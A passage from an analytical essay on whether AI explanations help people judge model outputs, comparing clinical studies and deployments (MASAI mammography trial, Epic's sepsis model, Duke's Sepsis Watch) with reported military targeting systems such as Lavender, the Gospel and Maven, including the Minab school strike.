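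The study is valuable because it used military personnel and a realistic system, and its results seriously challenge the assumption that soldiers will automatically obey a computer. But officers can trust human analysts more and still rely too much on the system. If, to use invented numbers, officers approved 80% of mistaken targets proposed by a human and 70% of those proposed by a program, they would be warier of the program but still approve most of its mistakes. If more detailed information then raised the program's figure to 80%, the gap would disappear and more civilians would die. The real effect might be beneficial if the extra information mainly led people to approve sound recommendations. The published accounts describe participants' willingness to approve strikes, but determining the effect would require comparing their responses to correct and incorrect recommendations.

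It is also unclear how far the result concerns explanation in the usual sense. Shereshevsky refers only to more detailed information. If this was evidence about the target, it was closer to a justification than to an account of what the model had computed. Sullivan's commanders, who need to know the facts behind a recommendation, would find such evidence more useful than a heat map.

Other studies have also found resistance to AI advice on moral decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, even when they agreed with the advice. None mentioned following the advice blindly, although people do not always notice what has influenced them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which researchers observed participants' actual choices about lethal force.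 The findings suggest that people may sometimes disregard a decision-support system's data.

These results are compatible with Holbrook's. His participants had to remember a symbol seen for a fraction of a second, and they believed the robot was good at that. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve a strike, which involves a judgement about acceptable harm. People may defer to a machine about what is in a picture but resist its advice about whether to kill. If so, an officer could weigh the morality of a strike carefully but accept without question the program's classification of the building as military. No experiment described here tested whether this happens.

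### How far the clinical findings apply to war

Because there is so little direct evidence, many claims about explanations in war rest on analogy with medicine. One is that heat maps will not stop officers from accepting a biased model's outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians. Another is that officers will judge targets better if a program presents the evidence for and against each one. The concern that a plausible explanation will persuade an officer to approve a bad target has even less support, because the clinical evidence for such an effect is itself thin.

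The analogy works best for image analysts who have several hours to study a fixed building. Like radiologists, they can interpret the image themselves and compare their interpretation with the program's. It works less well for a crew with seconds to act. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often when the task was harder, but this effect is small and they were given no explanations. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. This is plausible, but the article is commentary. Time pressure also varies within both fields, and a doctor on a busy ward may have no more time than a headquarters planning next week's strikes.

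Lack of feedback is a greater problem for the analogy. Chu and colleagues' general practitioners could adjust their trust because they saw how often the program was wrong, but officers may never learn who was in the building. Holbrook's participants also received no feedback, and they kept following random advice. A force could give its analysts feedback by training them on old cases with known outcomes, but this would help only if the old cases resembled the new ones.

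Radiologists have learned to recognise pneumonia, and experienced image analysts to recognise missile launchers, but probably no one has a comparable ability to recognise a fighter from thousands of phone records. An officer judging such a case may resemble the junior clinicians in the insulin study, who did worst when the explanations made no medical sense. The cadets' results suggest that training can improve how people use advice, but their task had three visible features and a definite answer.

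In the clinical experiments, there was also no enemy trying to deceive the user. The biased models in Jabbour's study made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so an alert clinician could in principle have learned to recognise it. An enemy can change the deception whenever officers learn to recognise it, and a faithful heat map will highlight wooden decoy trucks as readily as real ones. Most of these differences make an officer's task harder than a doctor's, so the failures of explanations in clinical experiments are more likely to carry over to war than the successes, although this is an inference from the conditions of war and not a measurement.

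It would be easier for armed forces than for hospitals to measure whether explanations help people catch a biased model's errors, because officers in an exercise expect their colleagues to deceive them and nobody dies if they choose the wrong building. A force could secretly replace its targeting model with a biased one for half of the exercise, give only some teams explanations, and count how many false targets each team approved. Outsiders would benefit only if the force published the results.

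## Trials and deployments in hospitals

Written cases and exercises can show how people respond to a program, but not whether installing it in a hospital leaves anybody better off. The evidence on that question ranges from a large randomised trial to ten months of observing radiologists at work. None of these studies gave explanations to some hospitals and not others, so the effect of explanation has to be worked out separately for each study.

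### A trial in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), although radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether a program called Transpara could be used to select which mammograms needed the second reading. Transpara, a deep neural network, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious findings on the images. These marks show radiologists where to look but don't explain why the program flagged those areas.

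Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which were not detected at screening but were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

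| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they could. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not show that the program prevented any. Nevertheless, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

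The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. Some may have been dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman, who was then treated unnecessarily. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That explanation would be more convincing if later screening rounds found fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

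The MASAI trial comes close to the kind of trial a new drug would need, and it supports London's view that doctors may use a well-tested program without knowing how it works. Radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings and no loss of specificity. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. At most, it removed the need for a second reader. The trial also had no group in which the program sorted the mammograms but did not mark them, so it cannot show whether the marks helped or whether a fuller explanation would have helped more.

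The results also come from one version of the program, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1% for the older one, while both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Because a score of 10 means that a second radiologist also reads the images, an update changes which women get two readings, and MASAI did not test the effect of that change.

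### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals installed a sepsis alarm before outsiders had tested it. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital.

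Epic had reported that its sepsis prediction model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a University of Michigan team measured 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting staff to 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That rate might be tolerable for an alert that only prompts a quick check. The model's small contribution to what clinicians already knew is more damaging. Of the patients with sepsis, only 7% had been flagged by the model but not treated in time by clinicians.

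Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can do well on that measure by detecting that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A later Michigan study went further and used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then did no better than chance.

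The first version of the model was a penalised logistic regression, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. This is a simple weighted sum, fitted by a method that keeps the weights small, so complexity was not to blame for these problems. Epic kept the model proprietary, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company responded to the 2021 study by saying hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. The inputs included antibiotics, and anyone who noticed this could have asked whether the model's output reflected decisions doctors had already made. A feature attribution might have raised the same question at the bedside.

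An explanation could therefore have given a useful hint, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia model. It could not have shown how many patients Epic's model missed or how the company dated the onset of sepsis, which belongs in the model's documentation.

Local validation exposed the problem only because the Michigan team questioned Epic's definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A hospital that used Epic's definition could have tested the model on its own patients and got a reassuring result.

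Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84, with the new one ahead at every site. It still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The new version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than the weighted sum it replaced. The comparison does not show that this added complexity caused the gain, because Epic also corrected faults in the old method and each health system tuned the new model to its own records.

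To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce this burden. But silencing may be risky, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026). They ran the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. The model reached 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. That method overstates its performance, because it ignores many false alarms, and patients without sepsis usually go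 home before the model has had much chance to produce one. The model reached only 0.62 when judged by how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the 0.62 fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert often silenced a later true one.

Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version of the alarm without local tuning. Wong's four sites had better results on a similar measure. Neither study measured whether the alarm saved lives.

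### Sepsis Watch

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep neural network that scores patients' risk of sepsis without explaining the scores. The model scores each adult in the emergency department every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team follows the scores on a tablet, which the doctors do not see, and telephones the emergency doctor about any patient above 60%. At that threshold, about one flagged patient in five had sepsis. The doctor decides whether to treat, and the nurse then tracks the treatment until it is complete.

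The team gave explanation a low priority because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, nobody fully understands how it develops, and the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. Knowing why the score was high would therefore seldom have changed what the doctor did.

The more pressing problem was that staff had stopped paying attention to alarms. An earlier sepsis warning had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the alerts. The team trained the new model on Duke's own records and compared it with other methods, and clinicians reviewed patients' charts to set the threshold. The model then ran for three months without affecting care. An outside board oversaw safety, and the team discussed switching the system off if it did not improve care. Staff also received a one-page sheet, modelled partly on drug labels, with a warning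 not to use the model in intensive care without further testing and a note that the model gave no reasons for high scores. This comes close to what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation.

Before telephoning the doctor, the nurses read through the patient's record because they expected questions. Nobody had planned this step. A doctor who heard that the patient had a fever, falling blood pressure and a high score could judge the first two for herself. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but the model's outputs do not, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a lot of work. The FDA doubts that a doctor has time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and at Duke a nurse did much of that work.

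The case shows that staff can accept an opaque model when they have other grounds for confidence, but it is weaker evidence that they were right to accept this one. The developers wrote most of the account, and Duke had licensed the model to a company in July 2019. The model scored 0.94 on six months of later emergency visits, but the paper gives no figures on whether patients did better. Sendak and colleagues also think that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot before they adjusted. Acceptance alone proves little, since hundreds of hospitals had also accepted Epic's first model.

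### Radiologists who disagreed with the program

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is mainly about disagreement between radiologists and AI. The researchers spent more than 500 hours in 2019 watching radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. Each had a neural network that produced results without explanations. The radiologists formed their own opinions before they saw the network's results, which is one of the proposed remedies for overreliance.

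In all three departments, the program's results differed from the radiologist's in most of the cases the researchers observed, and the radiologists could not tell why. One breast radiologist complained that the program had marked some calcium deposits and ignored others that looked identical to her. A colleague of the bone specialists asked whether their program used the wrist part of the image at all.

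Only the lung radiologists regularly used the program's output in their final judgement. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked up the patient's earlier scans. In one case the program marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged, and after examining them he accepted two and rejected one. Lebovitz and colleagues call such habits "AI interrogation practices", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the program. They determined whether there was a nodule, which is what they needed to know, without ever finding out how the program worked.

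In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the program or accepted its answer with little reflection. The breast radiologists each read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent under three minutes on each. They had seen the program mark so much harmless tissue that they usually dismissed its marks after a glance. They also had less to check the marks against, since a mammogram consists of a few views of the breast, whereas a CT scan lets the radiologist follow a suspicious spot from slice to slice. The bone specialists had only a single X-ray to check the program's answer against.

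Lebovitz and colleagues could not follow patients for long enough to know whose diagnoses were more accurate, so the study does not establish that the lung radiologists' approach was best. If the breast program was mostly wrong when it disagreed with the radiologists, ignoring it was sensible. The study covers one hospital and programs that are now several years old. It still shows that people can make good use of an unexplained output if they have the time and the images to check it, and that a radiologist who officially uses a program may pay it no attention.

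Both the American program and the Swedish MASAI trial involved mammograms. The American program gave radiologists more marks to check on top of a full day's work, while the arrangement in MASAI removed nearly half of the readings. This reduction may have made radiologists in MASAI more willing to take the marks seriously, though the programs and hospitals also differed in other ways.

### Checking a system after installation

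A model that works well when a hospital installs it can get worse as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Wong and colleagues could not measure how often this happens in their validation of the new sepsis model, because they collected their data immediately after installation, over periods of two to about 17 months. They state that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues. A hospital that skips this test has no initial measure of the model's accuracy to compare later results with.

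Bad results do not always lead hospitals to change models. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using its first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had good reason, since the model scored 0.84 at one of Wong's four sites, but they could know whether it worked well for them only by testing it themselves.

Sepsis alarms are also hard to monitor because they affect the data used to judge them. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, which makes the alarm look correct. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful alarm looks like a false one. Wong and colleagues describe this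 as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Other hospitals could follow their approach of checking that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch to a new model and keeping the old version running silently for comparison.

At Duke, the developers stayed responsible for Sepsis Watch after its launch. A monitor in their office showed the live system beside summaries of the model's output. A display like this would show if the number of high scores suddenly doubled, but not whether the scores were right. Checking that requires a review of what happened to the patients, and Duke's governance committee discussed individual cases of sepsis every month. The information sheet also included an instruction to stop using the model if its performance deteriorated.

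Explanations could help at that stage. If the alerts had doubled because the laboratory had started reporting lactate in different units, feature scores from a few hundred alerts would probably show lactate as a major contributor, and an engineer could check the records and correct the fault.

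## Targeting systems in use in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

No outsider seems to have tested a targeting system in use the way the Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis alarm. Most of what the public knows comes from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, unnamed officials who described an unpublished inquiry, official denials, and researchers working from satellite images and leaked or misplaced data. An anonymous officer may know what his own unit did but not whether other units did the same, and a spokesman can describe the rules correctly without revealing whether anyone followed them.

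### Lavender

The best-known account of AI targeting in Gaza, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the program marked about 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

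Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) reconstructs how such a program might work. In February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The developers give the model a list of known militants and a much larger group of people whom nobody has classified. The model looks for characteristics that distinguish the people on the list, so a high score means that someone resembles them. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests that belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones might raise a score. Nobody outside the military has confirmed which characteristics Lavender uses.

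The scores also depend on who is in the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the data included civil defence workers. If so, the model could work as designed and still give such workers high scores.

The officers said that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of the people it selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Because the sample came from people Lavender had marked, the 90% is its positive predictive value. The totals support this reading, since Lavender marked 37,000 people, and wrongly marking 10% of Gaza's civilians would have put the total above 200,000. A 10% error rate among the 37,000 would mean about 3,700 mistakes.

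The true number could well be higher. The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, so a police officer might have counted as a correct result. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, which would normally reduce the share of correct flags, and the 90% figure would no longer apply.

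According to the officers, reviewers did not have to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the army believed that the armed groups' military wings had no women. This check could catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but could not catch a man it had marked by mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

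### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case.

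Much of this reply is compatible with the officers' account, because it describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. The denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because +972 Magazine obtained footage of the Unit 8200 lecture in which the speaker described ranking people and choosing a threshold. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the military had also acknowledged in November 2023 using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". But the lecture concerned an operation in 2021, so it does not show how officers used such a tool after October 2023.

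*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the tools were used, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. There is good evidence that the military had a program that scored people, but the evidence for the 20-second review is weaker because it comes mainly from one officer. However, other sources also told +972 that the only required check was whether the target was a man.

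If the officers are right, adding an explanation to each score would have changed little, because a reviewer with 20 seconds and no duty to ask questions would hardly have read it. Some explanations might have helped a reviewer who had more time. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A faithful feature attribution could have shown that a man's score depended mostly on his phone. The reviewer would then have needed to know who was currently using the phone and when anyone had last confirmed it, which he could have learned only from a record of where the data came from.

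Old data may have been a problem in Gaza too. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but it resembled data journalists had described in a system for monitoring evacuation. An officer who used such figures to estimate how many civilians were in a block would have needed to know how old the figures were, because hundreds of thousands of people had moved.

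### The Gospel

A second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military has mentioned the program on its website, but less is known about how it works than about how Lavender works.

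According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the Gospel's targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts described power targets as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, the program could select exactly the buildings its users wanted, and a faithful explanation would show that it had. The fault would be in the kind of target the users chose, which people could see without understanding the model.

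### Maven in Somalia

American forces were using AI to find targets several years before the war in Gaza. Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. It later included the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars in November 2026, analyses Maven's early use in Somalia. It draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven's models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

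Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. The number of American strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare the strikes that used it with those that did not. They can compare the periods before and after its introduction, but other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven was introduced, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and American forces struck more often over the next two years. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each is carried out as carefully as before. Al-Shabaab, the main armed group, may also have moved its fighters closer to civilians, and monitors may have become better at recording deaths.

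Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 strikes killed six civilians before Maven arrived and 60 strikes killed 15 afterwards. Total deaths more than doubled, but deaths per strike rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, and a single bad strike could account for the difference. If strikes without Maven had become deadlier to the same extent, there would be no reason to blame the software. But comparing deaths per strike could hide an effect of Maven, because if it found targets faster and commanders therefore ordered more strikes, it could have raised the number of deaths without making any strike less accurate.

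The finding of no evidence that harm fell is easier to defend than a claim that AI caused the increase. It is also a fair reason to question promises that AI will make war safer for civilians. But it is not strong evidence that Maven had no benefit, because there were so few strikes.

A detector can correctly find a vehicle that is the wrong target, as a 2019 strike in Syria shows. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, according to Manson's account, as relayed by Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

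If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A heat map would have highlighted the vehicle accurately but shown nothing about the three men inside. The commander needed evidence about who they were and what they were doing.

### The school in Minab

By the 2026 war with Iran, Maven was helping planners assemble target lists, and the military was running Claude within it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and assessing whether each target fit the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

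On that first day, 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how the school building came to be a target. It had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, the school was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had a painted sports field and had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates without checking it against current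 images. Satellite images support this history of the site, but the account of the officers' actions comes from press reports of a preliminary military inquiry.

At that stage officials blamed the outdated record and thought it unlikely that an AI targeting tool had caused the error. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a July CNN report in which three unnamed sources said the targeting system had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for speed, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

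A flagged record needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the strike list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the same report. Analysts had been trying to update thousands of records before the war. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later. An analyst had noticed that the Minab compound had changed, but the note was in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the main targeting database.

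Bloomberg's report in September gave AI a larger role in the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials involved in the inquiry who said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed the rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Zee News adds that no member of those teams had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. These summaries do not mention Claude, so they provide no evidence on whether the language model contributed to the error.

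The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October, although officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. There was no sign of its release by early December. Everything known about the inquiry's conclusions therefore comes from anonymous sources.

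The two leaked accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN reported that the system produced warnings and commanders overrode them, while Bloomberg reported that staff wrongly assumed Maven would warn them. Both could be true if the warnings came from a database and never appeared in Maven, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. The difference matters because a better display would have helped the staff but not a commander who had read the warning and gone ahead.

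The overreliance that Bloomberg describes also differs from the kind measured in the clinical experiments, where clinicians accepted a program's wrong diagnosis. Staff at Central Command apparently treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Most explanation methods would not help with this, because they explain outputs, and the system never produced the warning that staff were counting on.

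### What an explanation could have revealed before the strike

No published account describes what Central Command's staff saw on their screens, so any view of what an explanation would have changed is an inference.

A heat map would probably have been of little use, because the analyst mainly needed a current image and time to look at it. If a model had classified the building from an image taken in 2013, the map might have highlighted the watchtowers. That explanation would have been faithful to the model, and the watchtowers would have been a sound reason to call the site military in 2013. On a recent image, the map might have drawn the analyst's attention to the sports field, but the field would have been just as visible without the map.

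A feature score might have helped slightly more. If Maven had ranked targets using several recorded facts about each one, the score could have shown that this building's rank depended almost entirely on the Defense Intelligence Agency's code. A careful officer might then have asked where the code came from, but the score would not have shown how old the code was.

A written rationale could have made matters worse. Given the database entry, a language model might have written that the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and that the Defense Intelligence Agency listed it as a military facility. An officer who checked the second statement would have found it true. The first would have been out of date, and its confident wording would have given her no reason to suspect this. The model might have done better if it could have searched the tool that contained the analyst's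 note, or the school's web pages. That improvement would have come from the extra evidence, which a plain list of search results could also have supplied.

A provenance record, giving the entry's source and date, would have addressed the actual fault. It might have shown that the code came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, that the latest image behind it dated from 2013, that nobody had confirmed it since, and that an analyst's note in another system contradicted it. An officer can understand such a record in a few seconds without knowing anything about machine learning, and can see from it that the next step is to get a newer image.

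Still, if CNN's sources are right, the system already contained part of this record, and the warnings did not stop the strike. Provenance records need to be backed by a rule about when a site can be targeted. For example, a force could keep a fixed site off its strike list until someone had looked at an image from the past month. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or roughly one working day for 20 analysts. The ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would take much longer. Even so, the estimate suggests that checking the first day's targets was feasible, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

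Such a rule can also fail, because an analyst under pressure might renew the date on a record without really examining the image. Software could help catch this. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. The number of real errors it misses is unknown, and staff who expect it to find them all would repeat the mistake that investigators reportedly identified at Minab.

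Provenance is easiest to use when a target depends on one entry in a database. A score like Lavender's could draw on hundreds of facts about a person, and a list of all their sources and dates would be too long to read. If a feature attribution faithfully picked out the three facts that mattered most, a reviewer could look up their sources and dates in the provenance record. The attribution and the record would both have to be right, and nobody appears to have published a test of the two together on a targeting system.

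### What an explanation could reveal afterwards

According to an early legal analysis in Just Security, commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for the Minab strike under the international rules on command responsibility unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. An inquiry can therefore depend heavily on records made at the time. The analysis described dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge.

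CNN's report complicates that assessment without overturning it. A warning that a record is old is not a warning that a building is a school, but it does make it harder to argue that the commanders did everything feasible to verify the target. An investigator would want the exact words of the warning, the time it appeared, and the name of the officer who approved the target despite it. A heat map or a rationale generated months later could not supply any of these. (A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.)

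Engineers could try to explain an AI output that contributed to a strike, but the force may not know whether there was one. The Pentagon has reportedly been unable to say whether it used AI in particular strikes in 2024. A one-line log entry for each strike, listing the tools the planners used, would have provided the answer, whereas an interpretable model would not have.

A record of whether each strike used Maven would have made the Somalia analysis much stronger. Researchers could have compared civilian deaths in strikes with and without Maven from the same months and under the same rules. Commanders may have used Maven for harder targets, which could have skewed the comparison.
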